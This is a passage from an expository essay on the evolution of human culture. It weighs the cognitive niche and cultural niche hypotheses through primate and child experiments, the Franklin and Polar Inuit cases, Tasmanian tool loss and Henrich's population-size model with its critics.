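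That addresses the concern that the apes were nervous, but a relaxed ape may still have little reason to treat a person's gestures as useful. The team mentions that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks and better on social ones, perhaps because people have bred dogs to live with them. This complicates the test, because a dog's success with human hints is not evidence that dogs are close to having human culture. Some of the children's lead may therefore also come from being used to people.

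The apes' upbringing is a smaller problem. They had grown up in close contact with people and lived in some of the richest surroundings available to captive apes, so deprivation probably does not explain their scores. It also does not explain why they matched the children on so many physical tasks.

Age is a harder problem, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children were toddlers. Herrmann's team chose toddlers to measure human abilities before schooling changed them. That is a reasonable way to find out which skills develop first, but it does not show how well adult humans reason without culture. Some reasoning abilities may mature later, as human bodies do, and no ethical experiment could raise people without culture to check.

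Other researchers have since given all or part of the battery to ten more primate species and four kinds of parrot, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*. Bonobos showed a pattern similar to chimpanzees. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, were surprised to find that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well as the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens.

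If baboons and chimpanzees score alike on a test, it may not be sensitive enough to show that chimpanzees and children reason equally well, although monkeys and ravens may also be cleverer than people had assumed. Such a test may also fail to measure some of what apes understand about others. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes experiments in which chimpanzees looked towards the place where somebody wrongly believed an object to be, as if they expected that person to search there.

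Social learning and individual reasoning may not be separate abilities. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo orangutans from Sumatra, where wild orangutans are sociable, with ones from Borneo, where they are more solitary. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems, although both groups lived in similar conditions. Forss and colleagues think that animals with more chances to learn from others evolve to be better learners in general, including when they are alone. If so, culture could have made individual humans cleverer.

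### A chimpanzee's memory for numbers

Chimpanzees sometimes beat adult humans at memory tasks. *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (Inoue and Matsuzawa, 2007) describes a young chimpanzee, Ayumu, who had learned the order of the numerals 1 to 9. Five numerals appeared at random places on a touchscreen before white squares covered them, and Ayumu had to touch the squares in numerical order. When the numerals were visible for only about a fifth of a second, he was right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for university students.

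Ayumu had practised for a long time and the students had not, so the comparison did not prove that chimpanzees have better short-term memories than people, although newspapers and popular books took it as proof. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans as a function of practice*, trained two people on the task, and both reached about Ayumu's level.

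Two people's results can show that humans are able to match him, but they are too few to show which species is better on average. It is still impressive that a chimpanzee can do this. Chimpanzees evidently remember what they have just seen well enough for many demanding tasks, so poor memory of this kind is unlikely to be what stopped them from spreading across the world.

### The three-stage puzzle box

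Herrmann's battery tested participants one at a time, but culture builds up in groups. Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, gave groups of children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a box with three stages. Sliding a door released a small reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further and release a better one, and turning a dial let it slide further still and release the best. The animals got carrot, then apple, then grapes, while the children got bigger and better stickers. The box had two sets of controls, so two participants could work side by side.

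Four groups of chimpanzees, 33 animals in total, had the box for 30 hours. One chimpanzee reached the third and last stage, and four others reached the second. After 53 hours, two capuchins had reached the second stage and none had reached the third. The children were three or four years old and had only two and a half hours, yet 15 of the 35 reached the third stage. The team also trained one female in each of four more chimpanzee groups to open all three stages, but watching her did little to improve the other chimpanzees' performance.

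The children treated the box as a shared activity. They told each other what to do 23 times, for example which button to push, and they gave away 215 of the stickers they had won. They also tended to copy what the previous child had done. The chimpanzees and capuchins never voluntarily gave each other food, and the team saw no clear teaching among them.

Every child who reached the last stage had been taught, had received stickers from others or had mostly copied what others did. Of the eight who never got past the first door, seven had none of this support. Dean and colleagues also tested other reasons why animals might not build on each other's discoveries. High-ranking chimpanzees did not monopolize the box, other chimpanzees did not ignore low-ranking ones, and theft did not discourage successful animals. The team concluded that teaching, imitation and generosity together make cumulative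 culture possible.

They argue that the children's success cannot have caused the help, because it is unclear why doing well would lead others to teach a child. But keenness could produce much of the correlation between help and success. A keen child stays near the box and so has more chances to hear instructions, receive stickers and learn by trial and error.

In *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) ran the missing control. They gave the same box to 35 other children of about the same age, each alone with an experimenter for up to 20 minutes. Nine reached the last stage without help, fewer than the 15 in the original groups, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

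The children on their own mainly had trouble getting started. Nineteen of them never opened the first door, compared with eight in the groups. Among those who opened it, 56 per cent went on to the last stage in both cases (9 of 16 solo children and 15 of 27 in the groups). Being in a group seems to have encouraged children to try the box more than it helped them with the harder stages. This comparison is rough, because the groups had much longer with the box.

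The result matters because researchers define "cumulative culture" in two ways. Some count any skill that improves as it passes from one individual to another. Others, in line with the kayak example, also require that nobody could have reached the result alone. If a four-year-old can solve Dean's box alone in 20 minutes, the box can meet only the first definition.

The chimpanzees' failure is still striking, since they had far more time than the children. In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the primatologist Victoria Horner says that chimpanzees can imitate and be generous, and may teach, but need more time to invent something and more demonstrations to learn it. She thinks that cumulative culture is extremely rare in other species, if it exists, but that the experiment did not show that chimpanzees lack it.

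### Chimpanzees and bumblebees that learned more than they could invent

In 2024, two teams tested animals against the stricter definition. Each team started with a box that no animal could open alone and then trained a demonstrator.

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, worked with 66 chimpanzees in two large forested enclosures in Zambia. Their box worked like a vending machine. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer against a spring, hold it open, drop the ball into a hole and let the drawer slide back, and a few peanuts then came out. About 75 balls lay around each box. In three months nobody solved it, though both groups managed to break off the lid and eat the nuts. The boxes stayed for another eight months, and no balls turned up inside them.

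The team then took one female from each group indoors and taught her the sequence in eight sessions of about 20 minutes. Over the next two months, 14 other chimpanzees learned it, each after seeing it done at least nine times. In a statistical analysis of who had watched whom, chimpanzees who had seen more successes tended to learn sooner. But one female, Renate, saw 406 successes and never managed it herself.

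No group continued without a demonstrator during those two months, and the team had moved the box to the edge of the enclosure. Still, after 11 months of failure, it would be a remarkable coincidence if 14 chimpanzees had suddenly worked it out for themselves. A better objection is that they may not have copied the whole sequence, since seeing that balls go in the drawer might have been enough for them to work out the rest. Van Leeuwen's team agrees that further studies need to settle this.

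Sceptics also suspect that animals given enough time or experience would reinvent most of what they seem to learn from others. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* describes an experiment in which some chimpanzees in a group without a trained demonstrator eventually discovered how to modify a tool. No experiment can prove that an animal could never invent something, so any claim that it couldn't depends on how long researchers waited.

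Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, found something similar in an animal with a far smaller brain. To reach sugar solution in a box, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red tab to turn the lid. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 to 72 hours, spread over 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. This is a long time for a bumblebee, as one study found that they forage for only about eight days on average before they die.

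Even training a demonstrator took two days, because bees would not push the blue tab until the researchers put a temporary reward under it. Fifteen untrained bees then each foraged with a demonstrator, and five of them learned to open the box without getting a reward for the first step.

All five bees that learned the task had partners that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees whose partners pushed the tabs separately learned it. The successful bees often walked close behind their partners, so their bodies made much the same movements. They may have needed only a tendency to follow another bee, not an understanding of the box or an ability to imitate.

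These experiments make it hard to argue that humans became dominant because only they can learn what they could not invent. But in both cases human trainers introduced the new skill, and nobody has shown that the animals would improve on it or keep it for generations. In Utrecht University's *Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics what they cannot innovate*, Van Leeuwen says that people are much more inclined to copy each other, even when an action seems pointless, and that the main cause of the difference between the species may lie elsewhere.

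### Is human culture open-ended?

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, argue that human culture is special because it can keep developing in new directions. They think researchers have been looking for the wrong difference, because animal cultures also accumulate changes and pass them on faithfully. Humpback whale songs, for example, spread between groups and become more complex over time (ASU News, *What makes human culture unique?*, 2024). Neither ability is therefore likely to explain why human culture is so good at adapting.

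In an experiment with homing pigeons, pairs flew home repeatedly from the same place, and researchers kept replacing one bird with a newcomer. The routes became more efficient as the birds changed, but this kind of accumulation is limited because a route home cannot get shorter than a straight line. Improvements to computers have no such obvious limit. Human culture also covers far more of life. The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* contrasts the few activities that culture shapes in animals, such as courtship and feeding, with the growing range it shapes in humans, from clothing to storytelling.

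The idea that only human culture is open-ended fits the evidence better than the claim that only humans have cumulative culture. It is also relevant to human dominance, because a species that could improve only one hunting technique would not have settled in both deserts and the Arctic. But "open-ended" describes the difference without explaining it. Language, planning, reasoning about causes and having hands could all allow people to keep finding new things to improve. The idea will be much more useful if researchers can predict which ability an animal would need to develop open-ended culture, and then test that prediction.

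### Better wheels without better understanding

Experiments with adults can track how people improve a tool. Many use a transmission chain, in which one person works on a task and passes the result to the next, who represents a new generation. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) used chains of five people in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*.

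Each person tried to make a wheel roll down a sloping track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide towards the hub or the rim. Weights near the hub make the wheel faster because it is easier to set spinning. An uneven arrangement can also make it faster if it puts the wheel's balance point where gravity gives it an early push. Each person had five attempts and saw the speed after each. The next person in the chain saw the last two arrangements and their speeds.

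The team also showed participants pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster. The wheels improved considerably along the chains, but people at the end were no better at this test than people at the start. Participants had kept and modified the designs that worked without learning why they worked.

In a second version, participants could also write down a theory for the next person. This did not produce faster wheels, evidently because a partly correct theory can stop people from finding something better. People usually inherited a theory about only one of the two principles, so they concentrated on that one and explored less of the other.

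This is some of the best experimental support for the cultural niche hypothesis. Rob Boyd, who gave the kayak example, worked on the wheel study and makes a similar case with Sarah Mathew and Thomas Morgan on the website Becoming Human.

In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, Osiurak and colleagues (2021) dispute the result. They repeated part of the wheel experiment and found that understanding increased along the chains as the wheels got faster. They argue that people get ideas from what they see others make and then reason about those ideas.

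So it is unclear whether understanding usually stays the same in this task. A short test can miss a vague but useful sense of what makes a wheel fast, and a small change in the questions could produce a different result. The first experiment still shows that a design can improve when people's scores for understanding do not, but it doesn't show that reasoning is unnecessary. Everyone in the chains knew that they should move the weights, that a higher speed was better and that they could compare designs. The experiment depended on this knowledge, most of which a chimpanzee would lack.

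### Do larger groups keep more skills?

A larger group is more likely to include someone who has mastered a difficult skill or who stumbles on an improvement, and others can then copy that person. Derex, Beugin and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity*. Players of a computer game saw how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, and earned points by making them. They played in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and could learn from what the others in their group had made. Larger groups were better at keeping both skills and improved their tools more often, while small groups tended to lose the ability to make good nets.

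Muthukrishna and colleagues (2014), in *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, varied how many people each learner could copy. In one task, participants used unfamiliar software to recreate a complicated picture, then left instructions for the next generation of participants. Skill rose over ten generations when each person could learn from five others, but not when they could learn from only one. In a second task, the first generation learned a set of climbing knots from an expert demonstration. Later generations got worse at tying them, but the decline was slower when each person had five people to learn from.

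An experiment with paper planes gave the opposite result. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), Fay and colleagues had 543 participants make planes, some of them after studying the planes of one, two or four people from the previous generation. Flight distance improved over the generations only when people learned from a single plane-maker. With more, they could study better planes but did not make good use of them, perhaps because there was too much to remember.

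Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. If a knot is hard to learn and easy to get wrong, a second teacher can supply what the first left out. A paper plane is simple enough for one person to improve by trial and error, and extra examples may only be confusing. People who made planes repeatedly on their own improved about as much as the chains with one model, so passing designs on added little beyond what practice could achieve.

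### From an afternoon to a million years

Improvement along a chain of children can be mistaken for cumulative culture unless they are compared with children who work alone. Reindl and colleagues describe studies in which the first child in a chain learned an inefficient method, such as a poor way to carry rice. Later children did better only because they stopped copying that method, and they ended up no better than children who had never seen it.

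Laboratory tasks also give people unusually clear feedback. They see a wheel's speed seconds after each attempt, so they can tell which design to keep. A hunter who changes the shape of a spear may need months to find out whether it kills more animals, and luck could easily hide a small improvement. Under those conditions, copying successful designs without understanding them would work more slowly, and some understanding of why a spear flies straight would be more valuable. But real populations had thousands of generations to improve their tools, compared with five in the wheel chains.

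Culture has also shaped everyone who takes part in these experiments. The adults had grown up around wheels, and even the youngest children had spent a year using language. Comparisons with apes are meant to get around this, but living chimpanzees are not human ancestors, and their lineage has been evolving for just as long as the human one since the two split.

Herrmann and colleagues treat a toddler's grasp of the physical world as roughly that of the common ancestor about 6 million years ago, and think the special social skills probably appeared after early *Homo erectus*. They base that date on fossil evidence that its brain grew in childhood much as a chimpanzee's does, and on the lack of elaborate cultural differences between groups at the time. The tests can't date these skills, so this is an educated guess. If it is right, hominins were butchering large animals long before they could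 learn from each other as modern children do.

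## Isolated peoples, stranded explorers and models of accumulated knowledge

Experiments on culture last from minutes to months, but some natural experiments have lasted years or millennia. Explorers have been stranded in places where local people lived well, and epidemics and rising seas have deprived small populations of knowledge they once had or could have learned from neighbours. These cases show how much people can achieve through intelligence when they lack such knowledge, the main point on which the cognitive niche and cultural niche hypotheses disagree.

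### What the two hypotheses predict

John Tooby and Irven DeVore, who proposed the cognitive niche, started from the defences that animals and plants evolve against being eaten. The psychologist Steven Pinker restates their argument in *The cognitive niche* (2010). Antelopes evolve speed and plants evolve poisons, while the animals that eat them evolve greater speed or livers that break down the poisons. Each change takes many generations. People can reason about cause and effect, so they can invent a trap or a way to remove a poison within one lifetime, much faster than the animals and plants they eat can evolve a defence.

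Pinker's example is an armadillo hunt by the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters knew from the insects around a burrow's entrance that it was occupied. They burned termite nest to fill the burrow with smoke, and sealed the other exits where smoke came out. After they had dug several holes in the wrong places, one man knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while the others listened for the knot through the ground. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo. Pinker says that the hunters had inherited some of these techniques and improvised others. He also considers language and cooperation a large part of the cognitive niche, because know-how is more valuable to people who can share or trade it.

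In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat, though they agree that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and causal reasoning. The Inuit of the central Canadian Arctic, for example, needed a powerful bow to kill caribou from a distance and had only driftwood, horn and antler to make it from. These materials are weak when stretched, so bow makers lashed a web of sinew to the side of the bow that stretches. They also made the bow short and thin, and curved it backwards to store more energy. The Inuit also had to know how to sew insulated clothing, build snow houses, burn seal fat in stone lamps and judge whether ice was safe.

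If reasoning matters most, clever adults stranded somewhere with time to think should work out how to live there, and a population that loses a useful tool should soon reinvent it. If inherited knowledge matters most, we would expect stranded people to die unless local people help them, lost tools to stay lost until someone reintroduces them, and people to often use good techniques without knowing why they work.

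That last prediction has some support. In Fiji, pregnant and nursing women avoid certain sea creatures that often contain toxins. They agree on which species to avoid but give different reasons. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Thorough soaking and toasting make it edible, but amounts of cyanide too small to taste can still do serious harm over the years. Even a clever cook who judged by taste might drop a step that was protecting her family. However, the people who first adopted these practices may have understood them better than their descendants do.

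### Why cheap copying is not enough

Supporters of the cognitive niche have a simple account of culture, in which a few people work something out and everyone else saves time by copying them. Boyd and colleagues argue that this kind of copying would not make a population any better adapted.

Suppose that working out how to find food yields 10 units of benefit but uses up 2, which leaves 8. The first imitators avoid that loss and get nearly 10, so imitation spreads. But conditions change, and as imitators become common, they more often copy somebody whose knowledge is out of date. Imitation stops spreading when copied knowledge works only 80 per cent of the time, because imitators then also get 8 on average, the same as everyone would get if nobody had ever copied.

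Copying helps the population only if it also leads to better knowledge. People can improve their knowledge by copying when a problem is hard and learning for themselves when it is easy, or by making small improvements to a bow they inherited. They can also copy whoever is most successful, even if they don't understand why that person succeeds.

This refutes the simple account, but it is weaker evidence against Pinker's, because it takes some intelligence to tell which problems are easy, whom to copy and whether a change to a bow improved it.

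### Stranded explorers

In 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, left Britain with two well-equipped ships and three years' food to look for the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, in what is now northern Canada. When food ran short, the men set off on foot, and all died. According to Boyd's *Culture*, a post for the Leakey Foundation, 129 men died, mainly from starvation and scurvy. Inuit families had lived in the region for at least 700 years, and the name of the island's main harbour means "lots of fat".

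The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He sought out the local Netsilik Inuit, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dog sleds. His crew survived and completed the first voyage through the Northwest Passage.

Boyd and colleagues conclude that Franklin's men were as intelligent as the Inuit and lacked only their knowledge. That lack of knowledge is probably the main reason they starved, but Franklin's expedition differed from Amundsen's in other ways. Franklin's men were ill, possibly with lead poisoning from their tinned food as well as scurvy. There were also 129 of them, far more than in Amundsen's crew, in a place where the Inuit lived in small groups. Even skilled hunters might have struggled to feed so many people in one place.

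Boyd and colleagues count the Burke and Wills expedition, whose leaders died in the Australian outback in 1861, as a similar case. But a list of famous disasters is a biased sample because it leaves out stranded parties that coped.

The first people to live in the Arctic had no locals to learn from, which is a better argument for human ingenuity than anything in the Franklin story. But they moved north gradually, whereas Franklin's men came by ship from a mild climate. According to Boyd and colleagues, people reached the latitude of Moscow by 40,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, so they had thousands of years to adapt what they already knew to slightly colder places.

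### Skills the Polar Inuit lost and regained

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a better test because they knew their habitat. The explorers Elisha Kane and Isaac Hayes, who spent winters with them in 1853 and 1861, reported that the Inuit had no kayaks, bows or leisters (three-pronged fish spears). They could not hunt caribou, could hunt seals for only part of the year and caught few of the fish that filled nearby streams.

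An epidemic in the 1820s had apparently killed many of the older people who knew how to make these things. Custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their belongings, so no old kayaks were left to copy. The Polar Inuit remembered that kayaks and bows existed but could not recreate them. In about 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population, which had been shrinking, began to grow.

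The new kayaks resembled the broad ones of Baffin Island rather than the slim ones of West Greenland, which suggests that the Polar Inuit learned the design from the visitors. A change in the climate or in the game animals might explain why they gave up some tools, but it would be a strange coincidence if every tool became useful again just as the visitors arrived. The population figures are harder to interpret because the epidemic could have caused much of the decline by itself.

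This is good evidence that people can need a tool, know that it once existed and still fail to reinvent it. It shows less clearly how long that failure would last, because forty years is less than two generations and a small group recovering from an epidemic had little time or food to spare for experiments.

### What happened in Tasmania

Isolation lasted far longer in Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, according to *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004). Aboriginal people on the mainland, 200 kilometres away, had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spearthrowers and many kinds of net.

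Tasmanians lost some of their tools over time. At the Rocky Cape site 7,000 years ago, there were three stone tools for every bone tool. By 4,000 years ago, there were 15. Bone tools vanished about 3,500 years ago. Henrich thinks people had used some of them to make warm clothing, based on wear on ancient bone tools and what Aboriginal people did on the mainland. Tasmanians later wore only loose wallaby skins and smeared grease on their bodies. Fish bones also disappear from the record about 3,800 years ago, although fish had apparently supplied about a fifth of the islanders' meat.

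The fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered at the site, rather than from fishing. Henrich replies that seal bones continue after the fish bones stop. An old claim that Tasmanians could not make fire is also doubtful, and at least some groups probably could.

Other archaeologists think Tasmanians made sensible choices. With plenty of seals and seabirds to eat, they may not have needed fish, and grease may have kept out the wet better than clothing did. Henrich tests this by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, which is colder but has similar wind, vegetation and game. People there fished, sewed clothes and used nets and bows. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. Their population was at least twice that of Tasmania, and they were still in contact with people further north.

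The comparison shows that a cold coast does not make people give up fishing. It is less convincing about toolkits in general, because people in a colder place may need more tools. Southern Australia is a better comparison for toolkits, since it is warmer than Tasmania and people there still had far more tools.

Henrich also mentions the Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia, who had little contact with the mainland. In a comparison of 23 foraging groups, the Tiwi and the Tasmanians tied for the simplest food-getting tools. But tropical foragers in that comparison tended to have simpler tools than temperate ones, so the climate could explain the Tiwi's simple tools.

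### How large a population must be to keep a skill

Henrich built a mathematical model to explain how people as intelligent as anyone else could lose useful skills. In the model, everybody tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. Most learners do worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment. The population's average skill then changes each generation by:

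−α + β(ε + ln N)

N is the number of people who can learn from one another. Alpha (α) is how far the most common result falls below the skill of the person that learners copied, so it is large for skills that are hard to learn. Beta (β) is how widely learners' results vary. Epsilon (ε) is a constant, about 0.577, from the lopsided curve Henrich uses for those results. A few learners do exceptionally well, so the average result is 0.577β above the most common one.

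The best person in a large population is usually further above average than the best person in a small one, because more people have a chance of being exceptional. With Henrich's curve, that lead is β ln N. The average learner falls short of the best person by α − εβ. Skill improves if the lead is larger than the shortfall and declines if it is smaller. The smallest population that can keep a skill is therefore the one in which they are equal:

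β ln N = α − εβ

ln N = α/β − ε

N = e^(α/β − ε)

If α is 7 and β is 1, ln N is 6.423 and N is about 616. At that difficulty, only about one learner in 1,100 does better than the person they copied, so a small group rarely has anyone good enough to make up for everyone else's losses.

Henrich estimates that 800 to 1,000 Tasmanians could have learned any given skill from one another. He starts from a population of about 4,000, assumes that men and women learned different skills, and excludes children. The lower figure also excludes older people. The table compares 800 learners with 4,000 for skills of different difficulty, with β set to 1.

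| Difficulty (α) | Smallest population that keeps the skill | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 227 | +2.87 | +1.26 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.87 | +0.26 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.87 | −0.74 |

The same fall in population slows improvement in the easier skills and makes the hardest ones decline. This could explain why Tasmanian stone tools got slightly better while other technology declined. It could also explain why lost skills stayed lost. A gifted person might reinvent a fishing net, but imperfect copying would ruin the design again within a few generations.

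*Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* distinguishes this kind of loss from loss by chance, in which the few people who know a technique happen to die or teach nobody. The Polar Inuit probably lost their kayaks by chance. Henrich thinks chance is a poor explanation for the losses in Tasmania, because people could have reinvented some of the missing tools over thousands of years.

Nobody has measured α or β for any real skill, so the threshold of 616 is only an illustration. The model shows that a fall in population could cause such losses, but it can't predict which tools 800 people would lose.

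### Objections to the model

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) give the most thorough criticism in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. They object that people in small societies do not all copy the most skilled person, and cite many studies which find that children learn mostly from their parents. In simulations where children copied only a parent, or everyone copied the most common behaviour, larger populations were no more skilled than smaller ones. When people copied at random, population size mattered only within a certain range.

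Henrich allowed for some learning from parents and found that it slowed change without altering the threshold. But his formula applies the copying loss only to people who copy the best person, so children who copy a parent lose nothing on average. If copying a parent were just as inaccurate and half of all learners did it, the threshold would rise from 616 people to about 380,000. Few if any forager societies were that large, so hardly any could have kept a skill that difficult. Real parents presumably pass on skills more accurately than this by teaching patiently or making a child practise, which the model leaves out.

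Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that a less skilled population would switch to simpler tools. If disease kills some members of a group that used to net 100 fish a day, and the survivors net only 90, they may well keep using nets because they have fewer people to feed. They could also practise more or trade for food.

Vaesen and colleagues say that bone points are the only type of artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. People made the points by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which were all harder to produce. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, while Henrich calls them crude rafts that women sometimes had to swim beside and pull.

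This is a serious problem for Henrich, because his model predicts the loss of the hardest skills. He could reply that the difficult skill was making warm clothes, and that people stopped making bone points when they no longer needed them for sewing. But clothes rot, so the evidence for this is indirect. The model may still help explain why Tasmanians had fewer kinds of tools than their neighbours, even if they never had most of the missing tools.

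### Do larger populations have more complex tools?

If Henrich is right, larger populations should generally have more complex tools. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested this while allowing for at least one other possible cause, such as climate or how often people moved. Only two supported the prediction. Michelle Kline and Rob Boyd found in 2010 that larger populations had more complex toolkits among 10 fishing and farming groups in Oceania. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), Collard, Ruttle and colleagues found the same among 40 groups of farmers and herders.

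The other six studies, which included hunter-gatherer data, found no link between population size and tool complexity once they allowed for other causes. In four of them, tool complexity was linked only to environmental risk, meaning how likely people were to run short of food. Even a small group has good reason to make elaborate fish traps if missing the salmon run would mean starvation.

*Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* notes that population size may predict toolkits better among food producers than among hunter-gatherers. Larger farming societies often have specialists, such as smiths and carpenters, who can spend years on one difficult craft. Vaesen and colleagues point out that neither of the two supporting studies accounted for specialists. Specialists could therefore explain the link without Henrich's mechanism, even though specialisation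 means fewer people learn each craft.

Group size is also a poor measure of N. A band of 30 that often meets its neighbours may learn from hundreds of people, while people in a village of 500 may have little contact with outsiders. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* finds that the effective number of learners can differ greatly from a head count, depending on whom people copy and who is connected to whom. This is a fair defence of Henrich, but it makes his hypothesis harder to refute. Unless researchers measure contact between groups before comparing their tools, they could explain away any failed prediction afterwards.

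The effect of population size also depends on how complexity is defined. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) defined it by how much a tool's parts depend on each other, rather than by how hard the tool is to copy, and found that population size mattered much less. Laboratory experiments on group size also gave mixed results, so it seems safe to say only that very small, isolated groups risk losing difficult skills. There is little evidence that each extra thousand people brings better tools.

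### When tools became too hard to invent alone

For most of prehistory, hominins may not have had much knowledge that a small group could lose. Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, looked for gaps in the dates of African sites with Oldowan tools. They found none long enough to suggest that hominins ever forgot how to make stone tools, even though populations were small. In Henrich's terms, simple flakes have a low α. Individuals may also have reinvented them often enough that any losses left no detectable gap in the record.

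*Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* dates the earliest evidence of cumulative culture to between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago. Some stone tools from that time are so hard to make that modern volunteers struggle to learn the method alone or just by watching. Hominins also began to fix stone points to wooden handles, which required several prepared parts and often glue. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* likewise interprets carefully prepared handaxes from Jaljulia in Israel as signs of cumulative culture.

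These dates are uncertain because they depend on judgements about what one person could invent. Modern volunteers haven't grown up among toolmakers, so a skilled hominin may have been able to work out more alone than they can. Archaeologists also have little evidence of early skill with wood, skin or plants. But if the dates are roughly right, cumulative culture is older than *Homo sapiens* and cannot by itself explain why our species spread across the world when it did.

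### The delay before world dominance

Brain size alone cannot explain why the wave of extinctions and the settlement of the far north came only in the last 60,000 years or so, since people had brains of about the modern size at least 200,000 years ago.

One possible answer is that the brain changed in a way that its size does not reveal, perhaps through a genetic change that improved memory or reasoning. *The acheulean handaxe* argues that this is hard to reconcile with the African record. Signs of modern behaviour appeared at several sites 90,000 to 70,000 years ago, disappeared between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago and later returned. A genetic improvement that had already spread would be unlikely to disappear and return, whereas a population can lose knowledge and rebuild it.

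Timing is also a problem for explanations based on population growth. Powell and colleagues use a model to attribute the new behaviour to larger, better-connected populations, but Vaesen and colleagues cite genetic estimates that Africa's population was shrinking between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago. Such estimates are imprecise and provide little evidence of how often groups met. Neither a better brain nor a larger population currently fits the dates well.

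The delay might not need a special trigger. Suppose useful knowledge grows by 0.01 per cent a year, so that it doubles about every 6,900 years. Over 200,000 years, more than 99 per cent of the increase would come in the last 60,000. Slow growth could therefore look like a long wait followed by a sudden breakthrough. Knowledge probably did not grow this steadily, since some of it disappeared, but the example shows that a late expansion does not prove a late change in the brain.

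Feedback between inventions and population could make the growth faster still. In the model in *Greater than the sum of its parts*, groups that meet combine their inventions. Some combinations let the land feed more people, who then produce more inventions. Most models leave out this feedback. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* notes that they usually hold population size constant, even though inventions such as farming and medicine change it.

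### What cooperation adds

Cooperation between groups could also have determined how much each group knew. If neighbouring bands trade, marry and visit one another, a child can learn from far more people than the few dozen in its own camp. If they fight or avoid each other, each band has to preserve its skills by itself.

Some knowledge is also of little use to a person working alone. Inuit seal hunters waited, sometimes for hours in the dark, beside the holes where seals came up to breathe. Each seal had several holes, so hunters worked in teams to watch as many as possible. A lone hunter with the same harpoon and skill would have gone hungry more often.

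Pinker explains cooperation between unrelated people through reciprocity, in which people help those who help them and punish those who cheat. Reciprocity requires a good memory for past favours and feelings such as gratitude, guilt and anger. The explanation works well for people who know each other or can ask about a stranger's reputation. It is less convincing for armies, markets and states, where most members never meet. These depend on laws, money and shared customs, which people inherit much as they inherit a bow design.

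*The origins of human cumulative culture* suggests that cooperation also shaped the mind. In this account, as hominins came to depend on foraging together and on what others taught them, natural selection favoured those who were better at teaching and sharing goals. These abilities would then be both causes and results of cumulative culture. This is plausible but hard to test, because fossils don't show how well hominins taught.

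Large-scale cooperation is probably essential to modern dominance, since no single band could run an industrial fishing fleet. It is less likely to explain the first extinctions, because small groups of hunters could have caused many of them.

### How far the hypotheses conflict

The two hypotheses have a lot in common. Pinker includes learning from others in the cognitive niche, and *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* gives individual intelligence a key role in cultural evolution. Franklin's expedition and the Polar Inuit are strong evidence against the idea that intelligence alone is enough, but Pinker does not claim that it is.

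Pinker disagrees with Boyd and colleagues mainly about how tools get better. He thinks people mostly design improvements because they understand how things work. Boyd and colleagues think people mostly keep whatever works, including lucky accidents, and copy successful people without knowing which of their habits matter.

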